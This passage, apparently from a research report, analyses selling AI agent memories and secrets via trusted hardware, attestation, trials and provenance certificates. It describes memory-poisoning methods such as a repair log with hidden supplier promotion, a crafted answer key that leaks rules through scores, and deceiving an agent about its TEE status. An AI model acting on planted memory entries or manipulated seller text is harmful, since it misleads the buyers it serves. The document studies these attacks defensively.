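If a secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can show only part of it. With a limit of 5,000 dollars, the owner of the 8,000-dollar rules would sell 5,000 dollars' worth for 3,750 and could earn 1,500 from the rest. The total of 5,250 is more than the 4,000 the owner could earn without a deal.

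Stephenson and colleagues estimate that the limit in practice might be about a billion dollars. They assume that three of five cloud companies would have to collude, that a company breaking in alone has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and that conspiracies are easier to catch than separate break-ins, which raises the chance of detection to 4.4%. A company that is caught would lose its whole protected-computing business, which they value at 7.5 billion dollars. If the companies' chances of being caught were independent, the limit would be about 340 million dollars.

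Splitting the secret protects it in storage, but the buyer's agent has to read it. If one machine puts the pieces together for the agent, k is 1 and the limit falls to about 38 million dollars. Several machines could instead run the agent jointly on the separate pieces, but this would be very slow for a large language model.

That is still far more than a repair log is worth. But the limit applies to the combined value of everything a single break-in would expose, so a machine that handles thousands of sales could become worth attacking even if no single sale is. The estimate also assumes the company decides whether to cheat. An employee who sells a copy of the rules risks a job and perhaps prison, but not a business worth 7.5 billion.

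### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that judges value correctly but makes random errors in its offers. The seller's agent refuses any offer below θω, and the buyer overpays with any offer above it. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so half the deals fail however small the errors are.

If the buyer's agent makes only small errors, it can compensate by offering slightly more. Suppose the fair price of the rules is 6,000 dollars, the factory would gain 2,000 by buying at that price, and its agent's offers are up to 100 dollars off in either direction. The owner rejects half the offers as too low, and the factory overpays by 50 on average on the rest, so its expected gain is 975. If the agent aims for 6,100, the owner accepts every offer, and the expected gain is 1,900.

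A budget limits the buyer's losses from large errors. In one example, the seller's share θ is 60% and the most valuable information is worth 10,000 dollars. The budget is 6,000 dollars, which is the price of that information. The buyer loses money on average once errors can exceed 4,000 dollars without a budget, or 6,000 dollars with it. The budget helps much less when the seller's share is larger. At 75%, the share in the example of the rules, these thresholds are 2,500 dollars without a budget and about 2,900 dollars with one.

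In this model, the errors are random and the seller cannot appear to have more than it does. But the seller writes the page that the buyer's agent reads, and AI shoppers have paid up to a fifth more because of one added sentence. The hardware keeps the rules secret but does not ensure that they are true, so an owner of worthless rules who convinced the agent that they were worth 10,000 dollars would collect the factory's whole 7,500-dollar budget.

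The factory could test the rules inside the TEE. It could supply 200 past faults whose causes it knows, and the program could have an agent diagnose them with and without the rules. The program would release the rules and the payment only if the rules improved the diagnoses by an agreed amount. The owner would never see the factory's faults, and no engineer would have read and remembered the rules during the test.

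### Whether agents act as if they are protected

The model also assumes that the seller's agent shows everything because doing so is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first tested this assumption on simpler problems. They built an app in which agents compared two people's private profiles for compatibility, but the profiles varied too much to score consistently. They then had AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate under the same rules, with the promise that nothing would leak unless the players reached a pact. They expected more alliances, but the players sent fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

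They suspected that the agents did not know whether to believe they were protected. A language model runs the same way inside a TEE as outside it, so it can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives.

In their main experiment, ten models each played the agent of an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details. There were ten inventions and four descriptions of the surroundings, with five runs of each combination, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything). The table shows the average for all ten models and for three of them:

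| What the seller's agent learned | All ten | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no protection | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| It is in a TEE, but attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

An unsupported claim of protection raised disclosure by almost half, and a passing attestation added little on average. The effect of a passing attestation varied widely, with seven models revealing more and three revealing less. GPT-4o revealed nothing in at least half of its runs, even after this evidence that it was safe. All ten models revealed less when attestation failed, but GPT-5.2 still revealed more than two fifths of the details.

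Bottazzi and Park did not use a real TEE, and they wrote the attestation results themselves. They point out that a real TEE would make the experiment hard to score, because nobody outside could read the replies. They also treat disclosure as a measure of how safe the agent believes it is, although an agent may hold back for other reasons, such as bargaining for a better price.

The results suggest that the owner of the rules should not rely on the agent to judge whether it is running in a TEE. A dishonest factory could run the agent on an ordinary computer and tell it that it was in a TEE. The owner can instead use a short conventional program to check a signature and compare two hashes before sending the rules anywhere. The agent can then have firm instructions to show everything.

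### A trusted model as the neutral party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a protected machine to run a single model as a neutral third party, rather than two agents that bargain. Both sides agree on the model, its instructions, what each may submit and which answers it may give. In one of their examples, research groups submit lists of their current projects, and the model answers only whether any are competing on the same question. In another, a regulator's model reads a company's code and reports only whether it stores private data unsafely.

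They require that the model keep nothing from one use to the next, that information flow only along fixed paths both sides can check, and that the model be capable of the task and behave as both sides expect.

The security of multi-party computation rests on mathematics, but someone has to write the question as an exact calculation, and more complex calculations take more computing resources. A model can handle a question that nobody can define exactly, such as whether twelve rules would add anything to a factory's existing practice. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a model gives weaker guarantees, because nobody can prove that it understood the question.

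One proposal is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The buyer and seller can fully check the model only if its parameters are public, but then the seller can practise on a copy until it finds wording that fools the model. Graphics processors at the time of the proposal were also not guaranteed to erase data between uses, so operators might have to switch them off and on again.

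In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether proposed solutions to 1,000 puzzles were right. Each puzzle involved coloring a network with three colors so that no two connected points matched. The model's judgments were right only 35% of the time. Of the solutions it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct solutions. The model dates from 2024 and is much weaker than today's. It wrote correct code to check the solutions more often than it judged them correctly. This suggests having the model judge whether a rule is useful while ordinary code counts how many test faults the rule got right.

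### What recent hardware weaknesses imply

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around this protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack on current Intel and AMD servers that requires control of the machine's software, brief physical access and inexpensive equipment. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD processors that require control of the machine's low-level software. AMD has released some fixes and planned to send others to server makers by December 2026.

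The attacks expose protected data, and some can also make a machine running the wrong program pass attestation. In one test, the researchers restored the victim's memory afterwards, so the victim saw no sign of the attack. If such attacks are hard to notice, p in the formula above may be well below 0.5%, and the value the hardware can protect falls almost in proportion to p.

The people who run a machine are best placed to attack it. Chip makers do not promise to prevent physical attacks, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says that trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not protect against all of them. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises anyone worried about such an attack to use a provider they trust or their own hardware.

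So when the rules are sold, neither the factory nor the owner should run the machine. A large cloud company with no stake in pumps is a better choice. But a standard attestation report shows what is running and on what kind of chip, not where the chip is, so a factory could run a genuine TEE in its own basement and pass it off as a cloud company's. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can also redirect a connection meant for a genuine protected machine to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

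*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence of where a machine is. Many servers contain a second security chip, for which the cloud company can issue a certificate. The system links that chip's signed statement to the processor's, so that both must come from the same machine. The researchers tested it on Google's cloud. Flashbots, a blockchain company where several of them work, has since added checks for Google Cloud to its attestation software.

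The cloud company could still attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that it won't, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the value of the secret. The owner still has to trust the cloud company, but one with thousands of customers has much more to lose by stealing the rules than the factory does. The owner can also refuse to use a machine whose attestation report shows outdated firmware.

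### Where companies use it

The largest deployments protect people's messages to AI systems. WhatsApp uses TEEs for its Private Processing system, which SC Media lists among those affected by the redirection problem. Shiina and colleagues mention a Microsoft service that runs AI models on encrypted requests, and similar projects at OpenAI and Anthropic. In these services, the hardware protects customers from the company that provides the model. The sale of the rules requires protecting both the buyer and the seller, which developers have so far done mainly in prototypes.

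A marketplace that NVIDIA describes comes closer. Customers lease an AI model and train it further on their own data inside protected machines, and programs on a blockchain enforce the terms of the lease. The repair log could work the same way. The factory would send a description of each fault to a protected machine, which would look it up in the log and return a diagnosis. The owner could charge for each diagnosis, and the factory would have no copy to resell.

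Leasing suits the log much better than the rules. Each diagnosis reveals a little about a few of the 20,000 repairs, so a factory with a hundred faults a year would take a very long time to reconstruct the log. But a factory that asks about a pump that vibrates only under load, and is told to check the coupling before the bearing, has learned the whole rule after paying for one diagnosis.

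## Testing what an AI agent's memory is worth to another agent

A factory that leases the log or buys the page of rules still has to find out whether either would improve its own agent's repairs. Both belong to a class of goods that Chen and colleagues call memory artifacts. A stored file is a memory artifact if it meets four conditions:

- *Derivation.* Its content comes from a record of real interaction. A prompt that someone writes by hand need not depend on any history, so it does not count.
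- *Persistence.* It remains available after the task that produced it has ended.
- *Separability.* A different agent can load it. Knowledge that exists only in a model's parameters does not count, because nobody can hand it over without the model.
- *Efficacy.* Loading it changes what an agent does in at least one situation.

Chen and colleagues write about personal memories, so they add a fifth condition, person linkage, which requires the content to reveal something about a particular person. A user's preferred date format meets this condition, unlike the pump log.

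The log and the twelve rules meet the four general conditions. If an engineer copied the same twelve rules word for word from a textbook, the copy would not be a memory artifact. Efficacy requires only a change in behaviour, so a genuine memory can still make an agent worse.

### Value as a difference in results

Chen and colleagues measure a memory's value to a buyer by how much it reduces the buyer's expected loss, as a share of the reduction that perfect knowledge would bring. For a factory that would otherwise guess, the log that is right 80% of the time cuts the expected loss per fault from 500 dollars to 200. Perfect knowledge would cut it to zero, so the log scores 0.6. The same log scores 0 for the factory whose mechanics are already as accurate as it is. Two buyers can also rank the same two logs in opposite orders, so no single score per log can be correct for both buyers.

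This score can never be negative, because a buyer who makes the best use of information is no worse off for having it. AI agents often don't make the best use of it. A trial therefore needs a measure that can fall below zero:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[S(t,m)-S(t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $S(t,m)$ is 1 if the buyer's agent (the host) succeeds at task $t$ with memory $m$ loaded, and 0 if it fails. $S(t,\varnothing)$ is its result without $m$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The host should keep all its other memories in both runs, because otherwise the factory may pay for rules its agent already follows.

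The runs without the memory are needed to show whether it helped. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investments, reports that many systems decide which memories to keep based on whether the tasks that used them succeeded. A memory can then get credit for tasks the agent would have completed without it.

### Experiments on shared memory

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, had ten agents answer 50 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. The agents shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from those attempts. Their success rate reached 62%, a level a single agent needed 500 questions to reach, so an agent's experience was about as useful to the others as to itself. But all ten agents were of the same kind, and they seem to have answered the same 50 questions in different orders,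 so one agent's success could help another with the same question. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes memory chips.

Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, tested a more varied population of agents. Agents running on many different models filled a shared store with records of successful runs, and 34 models then used it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the average success rate rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% when a small program chose which record to show the agent. The researchers trained that program on the difference between agents' results with and without a given record, which is Δ for a single record.

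In WebArena, where agents use websites, the success rate rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more successes in 88 tasks. The store held no failed runs, and the study did not cover contributors who might add malicious records.

### Why the same memory can help one host and harm another

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write notes on 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. The answers were random codes, so a model without notes would score about zero.

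| Model answering | With its own notes | With the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes, which had kept 85.6% of the necessary facts in a preliminary check, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. With Llama's notes, Qwen did 13 points worse than with notes it wrote itself from the same history, but 34 points better than with no notes. Llama's notes could therefore still be worth buying for a buyer that doesn't have the history and so can't write its own.

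Goyal and Ray also had the models fill in records with fixed fields instead of writing freely. Which model had written the record then made almost no difference. But the researchers had designed the fields to suit the questions, which is harder for a seller who doesn't know what the buyer will ask.

An agent can do worse with another agent's memory than with no memory. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave a small Qwen model a memory built from a larger Qwen model's work. Its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 42.7% with no memory to 34.1%. On 500 mathematics problems it fell from 52.2% to 50.6%, which could be chance, but a memory built from the small model's own work raised it to 60%. Chang and colleagues suggest that a memory mixes knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote it. To separate them, they compared different models' attempts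 at the same task and kept only advice that distinguished good attempts from bad ones. With the resulting memory, the small model scored 74.4% in programming and 67% in mathematics.

In *MemRL* (2026), a memory built by the stronger Gemini-3-pro raised Qwen3-235B's score on HLE, a benchmark of very hard exam questions, from 15% to 53%. But Gemini had built the memory by going through HLE ten times, so some of the gain may come from stored answers. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) reports that a small model gained about 1.3 points from other models' memories, while larger ones gained nothing or did slightly worse, probably because they already knew most of the content. Kim, He and colleagues found hardly any relationship between a host's gain and how much stronger or weaker the memory's producer was. A buyer can't predict the result from the two models'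 strengths and has to test the particular pair.

A memory's value to another agent depends at least as much on the tasks as on the model. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026), moving a memory to a different set of questions hurt performance more than moving it to a different model. The loss is smaller when the tasks are closely related. *MUSE* (2026) tested an agent on 140 scientific programming tasks. The agent got 44.3% right without memory, 62.1% with memory from a different set of such tasks, and 66.4% with memory from the same set.

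Rules seem to transfer to new kinds of task better than raw records do. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six kinds of programming task, always with memories from the other kinds. General advice raised the average score by 3.7 points. Raw records of commands raised it by 1.1 points and lowered the scores on two of the six kinds. One agent followed the commands in an old record step by step and failed because its own task was different. Most of the useful advice concerned ways of working, such as testing a change before submitting it. The twelve rules might therefore help with a pump the log never covered, but the advice that transfers best is also what a competent host is most likely to know already.

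Memories also go out of date at different rates. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a memory lost about 3% of its value per period for a buyer who wanted general facts, and 28% for a buyer who wanted to know one person's tastes. After three periods, it would keep about 91% of its original value for the first buyer and 38% for the second.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on customer support, IT and personal errands. Some tasks depended on a fact from an earlier session. When outdated records made up a large share of an agent's memory, success in customer support fell by up to 25 percentage points.

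A correct memory is useless if the agent ignores it. The retrieved text contained the right, current value in 55 of Mishra and Mishra's tests, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Changing the software that stores and retrieves the memory changed success by up to 60 points. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found a similar problem with skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads when needed. Agents did worse when they had to pick out the useful skills from irrelevant ones, and worse still when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. The factory should therefore test the log with the retrieval software it will use.

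### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose the factory tests a memory on 200 past faults. Its agent diagnoses 100 correctly without the memory and 120 with it, so the success rate rises from 50% to 60%. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{200}} \approx 0.097$$

or 9.7 percentage points. The true gain could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 19.7 points. If the factory has a hundred faults a year and saves 1,000 dollars on each extra correct repair, the memory could be worth 300 dollars a year or 19,700. More tasks narrow the range slowly:

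| Tasks run with and without the memory | Margin (percentage points) | Plausible annual value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.4 | −9,400 to 29,400 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 300 to 19,700 |
| 800 | 4.9 | 5,100 to 14,900 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 8,100 to 11,900 |

The trial can barely distinguish a useful memory from a useless one, because a memory that really adds 10 points would fail to show a statistically significant gain about half the time.

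How sure the factory can be after seeing a 10-point gain also depends on what share of the memories for sale are useful. A memory that truly adds 10 points is about seven and a half times as likely to produce this result as one that adds nothing. If half the memories are useful, the factory can be 88% sure that this one is, but if only one in ten is useful, it can be 45% sure.

The factory can estimate the gain more precisely from the same 200 faults by comparing the results with and without the memory on each fault. Suppose 30 faults are diagnosed correctly only with the memory, 10 only without it, and the other 160 have the same result both times. The gain is still 10 points, but the margin of error shrinks to 6 points because the 160 faults with the same result no longer add noise. This helps less if the agent's answers vary a lot between runs, so the factory should run each fault several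 times.

Related faults widen the margin. If the 200 faults come from 40 pumps, five from each, the memory may help with all five faults from a pump or none of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same pump, the margin grows from 9.7 points to 14.4. Mishra and Mishra allow for this by treating each group of linked tasks as one unit when they calculate margins.

A factory that tries many memories also has to allow for luck. If it tests ten worthless memories in separate 200-fault trials, the one with the best result will appear to add nearly 8 points on average. The factory should test the winner again on new faults before buying it.

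Published results can be just as uncertain. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found that rules drawn from earlier runs raised an agent's success on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, from 69.6% to 73.2%. That is six more successes in 168 tasks, well within the margin of error for independent runs. Jayaram and colleagues describe the results as evidence of feasibility rather than a complete evaluation.

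Detecting small effects takes a much larger trial. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) ran 5,280 evaluations of financial tasks under each condition. Skills prepared by people raised the average score by 16.2 points, plus or minus about 1. Skills the models wrote for themselves added 0.5 points, with a plausible range from −0.2 to 1.1. The trial was large enough to show that these self-written skills were close to useless in that setting. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which covered more varied tasks, self-written skills lowered success by 8 to 12 points.

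Short tests can still rule out very bad memories. Goyal and Ray checked how well accuracy on 20 questions predicted accuracy on the other 140 about the same history. The prediction was off by about 10 points on average, so they recommend using a short test to reject obvious failures but not to give final approval.

### What a trial reveals

No one can measure what the memory adds to the host without loading it into the host, which brings back Arrow's paradox. If the factory runs the trial on its own computers, it gets a copy of the memory before paying. Chen and colleagues suggest letting buyers send questions to a closed test environment, or replaying past tasks under audit. Protected hardware could provide the closed environment.

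But a test score can leak content, just as an inspector's verdicts can. Suppose the factory sees only the total number of correct diagnoses. It submits 120 copies of a fault covered by rule 1, which names one of 16 parts to check first. It numbers the parts from 0 to 15 and writes a false answer key that marks part 1 as correct for one copy, part 2 for two copies, and so on up to part 15 for 15 copies. If the agent names the same part every time, its total score is that part's number. This is another reason for a neutral party to choose the test faults, and that party should check the answers too.

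The log, the rules and a preference file differ in how much an honest trial gives away. If the factory sees all 200 diagnoses, it learns something about 200 faults, while the log has 20,000 repairs. Even with three records for each diagnosis, it sees at most 600 records, or 3% of the log. The owner can therefore offer a trial large enough to be informative without giving away much of the log.

Testing the rules takes just as large a trial, but they leak much sooner, even if the factory sees only the diagnoses. If the 200 faults are spread evenly across the rules, the factory sees each rule applied about 17 times. The owner should release only the totals with and without the rules. These show whether the rules help overall, but not which rule is responsible.

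A buyer can test a preference file with very few tasks because its effect is large. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, agents without memory failed every task that depended on a fact from an earlier session, while agents with memory usually succeeded more than 50% of the time. But even one task may reveal a preference to the buyer, as when an agent books an aisle seat.

The disclosure also harms the user, who may not have agreed to the trial, and declining to buy doesn't undo it. Chen and colleagues define an entanglement coefficient as the share of a memory's value to the buyer that nobody can extract without exposing the user. It is 0 if an anonymous version would be just as useful and 1 if any useful version exposes the user. A file whose only purpose is to predict one user's choices has a coefficient close to 1, so removing names won't make a trial of it safe, and the buyer may do better to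 ask the user instead.

### Memories that carry errors or hostile instructions

A trial measures average improvement, so it can miss rare but serious harm. If a memory causes no damage in 200 test tasks, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 1.5%. At a factory with a hundred faults a year, that would be one or two cases a year.

Jayaram and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from all its runs absorbs mistakes from the failed ones as readily as lessons from the successful ones. They also warn that memories accumulate duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions unless something checks each new entry against the old ones. This risk applies to a buyer who merges a purchased log with its own, which adds thousands of entries at once.

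The seller may also have planted errors. Memory poisoning means putting false information or instructions into an agent's memory to influence its later decisions. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes three ways it can happen: an agent writes false entries into a shared memory, an agent stores harmful text it read elsewhere, or a contributor behaves well for a long time before adding bad entries. Selling a poisoned memory is easier, since the buyer loads the whole file willingly. For example, a repair log might contain accurate diagnoses but also recommend one supplier's parts for every replacement. A trial that scores only the diagnoses would not detect this.

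*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups the proposed defences by when they act:

- Before storing an entry, the system can scan it, look for anomalies, or require evidence of where it came from.
- When retrieving entries, it can give less weight to sources it trusts less. It can also answer from each entry separately and then combine the answers, so that one bad entry has limited influence.
- Before acting on an entry, it can check the entry again.

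The buyer also needs a way to trace and remove bad entries later. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a standard format for memory operations that records every new entry, so an operator can trace a harmful one to the request that created it. If a harmful entry is mixed with legitimate ones, the system sets it aside for a person to review. Jayaram and colleagues keep memories in separate compartments, which would let the factory load the log without merging it into the agent's own records. But deleting the log may not undo its influence, as Yao and colleagues found in their tests of forgetting.

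The factory can reduce the danger from the log by importing it into fixed fields, such as pump type, symptom, repair and outcome, and discarding any other text. This leaves little room for hidden instructions, though the entries can still be false. The factory can't filter the rules this way because they are instructions, but a mechanic could read all twelve before the agent follows any of them.

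## Provenance certificates and markets for agent memory

A buyer who worries about invented or planted entries would like proof of how the seller's agent produced its log. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrastructure for Valuable, Tradable, and Verifiable Agent Memory*, propose a market built on such proof. They argue that an agent's owner can sell its memory if buyers can verify that the memory is authentic, that real computing effort went into it, and that a compatible setup produced it.

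### How ClawGang and MeowTrade work

The proposal has two parts. ClawGang certifies memories, and MeowTrade lists and transfers them. An automated summary of the paper describes the process as follows:

1. The owner registers the agent with a group, which the system calls a gang. Attested hardware confirms which program is running and ties the agent to its group.
2. The agent sends its paid requests to a language model through a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware records them in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
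3. From time to time, the system publishes a commitment to the log, so that the owner can't rewrite old entries later.
4. The owner lists part of the log on MeowTrade. The listing shows some fields in plain text and only the hashes of the others, so a buyer can check that the visible fields belong to the certified log.
5. The buyer places the payment in escrow, either with a third party or with a program on a blockchain.
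6. The seller delivers the file, and the sale is complete only if the file matches the commitment.
7. The buyer can leave feedback with a token that proves the purchase.

The hidden fields make this a form of partial disclosure. The owner of the pump log could reveal the pump type and date of every repair but hide the symptoms and remedies. A factory could then count how many of the 20,000 repairs involve its own kind of pump, without seeing anything that would help it fix one. The factory still couldn't tell whether the remedies were right.

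The only field that matters in the twelve rules is their text. The owner could reveal how many tokens the model read before writing them. A large number would suggest that the rules came from a long log rather than a few lines, but it wouldn't show whether they are any good.

As in other exchanges of this kind, the delivery check doesn't help a buyer who receives exactly the agreed file and finds it useless. MeowTrade relies on ratings to show whether a file is useful, and attaches them to each listing rather than to the agent as a whole. A new listing has no ratings, so its first buyers have to guess, and an owner could buy its own listing to give it a good rating.

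If someone finds a flaw in the hardware, the attestation records show which versions it affects, and owners can update their machines and register again. Buyers can then give less weight to certificates from the affected machines. This also hurts honest owners, who can't redo several years of repairs.

### Three other proposals

*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) is a file format and software for moving an agent's memory to an agent that runs on a different model. Each entry has an identifier calculated from its contents and lists the earlier entries it came from, and the owner signs the whole file. Ravindran altered single entries 1,000 times, and the software detected every change. Passing this check shows only that nobody has changed the file since the owner signed it, and the owner could have signed records of repairs that never happened.

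The links between entries could show a buyer how many repairs support a rule. But when the software exports a rule with proof of its origin, it includes every entry the rule came from. To prove that "check the coupling before the bearing" is based on four hundred repairs, the owner would have to hand over the records of all four hundred. If the owner handed over only the entries' identifiers, the buyer couldn't tell whether they referred to real repairs.

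The format also has access tokens, which can permit an agent to read entries but not to pass them on. This is a sensible control among agents of one company, but a buyer who runs the receiving software can change it to ignore the restriction.

In a pilot with 50 tasks and three pairs of 2024 models, agents that received a memory averaged 84 to 88% of the original agent's success, compared with 35% for agents without it. A buyer would learn the figure for its own tasks only after loading the memory. Ravindran mentions a marketplace of vetted memories, such as one for financial analysis, as future work.

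*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026), an early draft, proposes that people own their agents' memories and trade them over a decentralized network. Agents use the network to find memories, obtain permission and exchange them. Each memory comes with its context, owner, access permissions and version, but no information about its quality. The design also assumes a filter that keeps beneficial knowledge and removes harmful knowledge, but the paper doesn't explain how the filter tells them apart. Buyers would need to make much the same distinction to judge a memory before paying for it.

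Wang and Chen (2025), in *MIRIX*, describe an assistant that takes a screenshot of the user's computer every 1.5 seconds and turns the screenshots into organized notes. They imagine a marketplace where people choose which of their memories to share and trade productivity tips, specialized workflows and life advice. Their plan gives buyers no way to judge whether a workflow is good. One of their examples partly avoids this problem, because fans would subscribe to an AI persona based on a celebrity's memories and could talk to it for a month, then cancel, without ever receiving the memories themselves.

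| Proposal | What a stranger can check before paying | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ClawGang and MeowTrade | Which model produced the log, when and with how much computing, plus any fields the seller reveals | Whether the recorded events happened, and whether the log would help |
| Portable Agent Memory | Whether entries the seller hands over have changed since signing | Whether the entries are true or useful |
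| Memory as Asset | The owner, permissions, version and context | Whether the content is true or useful |
| MIRIX marketplace | Whatever the user chooses to share | Whether the content is true or useful |

Only MeowTrade lets a buyer check evidence about hidden content, and most of that evidence concerns how the seller produced it.

### Why proof of effort is not proof of value

The pump log illustrates Chen and colleagues' objection that a memory can take a lot of computing and still be worthless. Suppose the agent makes one request to a language model for each of the 20,000 repairs, at two cents per request, for a total of 400 dollars. A forger could invent 20,000 faults, send them through the certified hardware and receive a genuine certificate for a worthless log. The certificate would prove that a model had answered the requests, but not that the faults had occurred.

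Certification raises the cost of forgery from almost nothing to 400 dollars, but a factory with a hundred faults a year might pay 30,000 dollars for a good log. Forging such a log would be unprofitable only if each request cost at least 1.50 dollars, and honest owners would have to pay that too.

Effort is a better guide to value when the buyer could do the same work. Suppose an agent has compared 500 suppliers of pump seals using public information, and the certificate shows that the search cost 50 dollars. A factory about to run the same search would save 50 dollars and some time by buying the results, even if the search found nothing, because it would know not to repeat it. It has no reason to pay much more than 50 dollars, so the certified cost is close to a ceiling on the price. That limit doesn't apply to the pump log, because nobody can recreate years of broken pumps by paying for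 the model requests again.

More computing also can't make a memory worth more than the agent's history it was built from, as Chen and colleagues prove with Blackwell's theorem. If the log is worth 300 dollars per fault to a factory, rules that come only from the log can't be worth more, however much the owner spent writing them.

This limit assumes that the buyer uses the log perfectly, which real agents can't do, and that the rules contain only information from the log. But a language model writing the rules also draws on what it learned about pumps in training. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, memories based only on a person's own history never exceeded the limit in 11,200 checks. Memories that also filled gaps with knowledge about people in general exceeded it in 68% of checks, but never by more than 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Buyers have little reason to pay for that extra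 knowledge if their own models already have it.

### When a market spoils its own supply

Provenance certificates can't stop people from changing what they let an agent record. Chen and colleagues model a platform that sells files about its users' preferences. An accurate file can harm the user, for example by helping a shop work out the most they would pay. Users who know this can mislead the agent, but this takes effort.

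Suppose an accurate file costs the user 2 dollars for every company that buys it. Reducing its accuracy by a tenth takes effort worth 50 cents, and the effort grows with the square of the reduction, so halving the accuracy takes 12.50 dollars' worth. The user then does best as follows:

| Companies that buy the file | Payment to the user per company (dollars) | Accuracy the user removes |
|---|---|---|
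| 10 | 0 | 20% |
| 30 | 0 | 60% |
| 30 | 1.50 | 15% |
| 30 | 2.00 | None |

The table shows the payments for a fully accurate file, and less accurate files receive proportionally less. Without payment, the files get worse as the market grows. A platform that covers the user's losses gets accurate files, so payment is fairer and also improves quality.

The model is about files that describe a person, and the pump log could be one. If it names the mechanic who did each repair, and other employers can buy it, mechanics have a reason to report failed repairs as successes.

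Many users may not know that a platform sells what it records. They don't mislead the agent, so they supply accurate files without being paid, and the platform gains by keeping them unaware. If a law required only disclosure, some of them would start misleading the agent and the files would get worse. Requiring only payment would leave people in files they never agreed to. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend requiring both.

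Selling a file more widely can also leave it out of date. A preference file stays accurate because the user keeps correcting it, and each new buyer gives the user another reason to stop. In the model, when user and platform contribute about equally, the best arrangement gives both a continuing share of the revenue. A single payment doesn't help, because the user keeps the money whether or not the corrections continue. Giving one side all the revenue doesn't work because the platform also has to maintain the file.

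Chen and colleagues assume that certificates work perfectly and that buyers know how well each file suits them, so these problems would remain even if every technical proposal above succeeded. They also assume, more doubtfully, that every harm can be measured in money and that accurate files do more harm than inaccurate ones. But a file that wrongly suggested someone was in debt would give that person a reason to correct it.

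The evidence for the model is also limited. The simulation uses the formula to calculate how much users mislead the agent, so it can't test whether they would. It does suggest that misleading behaviour could reduce quality much less than the formula assumes, since the reduction in the simulation was only about 16% as large. Chen and colleagues also accept that if users contribute almost nothing to keeping files accurate, the argument about upkeep fails and platform ownership would be efficient.

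### Separate certificates for provenance, performance and permission

Chen and colleagues propose that markets issue three kinds of certificate. A provenance certificate records how the memory was made. A performance certificate gives the memory's results for a particular kind of buyer, task and model. A permission certificate states who may use the memory, for what purpose and for how long.

They oppose combining these into one trust score. If a log scored 100 for provenance, 100 for permission and 0 for performance, its average would be 67, the same as a log that scored 67 on all three. A buyer who saw only the average would find out that the first log is useless only after paying.

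Permission can also mislead buyers about quality. Suppose a market pays people a flat 10 dollars for each sale of a file about them. The harm from a perfectly accurate file is spread evenly from 0 to 20 dollars across people, and a half-accurate file does half the harm. Everyone with a half-accurate file will agree to the sale, but only half the people with a perfectly accurate file will, because the sale would harm the others by more than 10 dollars. A buyer who looks only for files with permission will therefore find more of the half-accurate ones.

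This bias disappears if the payment rises with accuracy. At 10 dollars for a perfect file and 5 for a half-accurate one, half the people in each group agree. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and permission ranged from −0.45 to −0.24 with flat payments, and stayed within 0.03 of zero when payments depended on accuracy. The simulated people followed this rule by design, so the result illustrates the argument without testing it. If inaccurate files do more harm than accurate ones, the bias is reversed.

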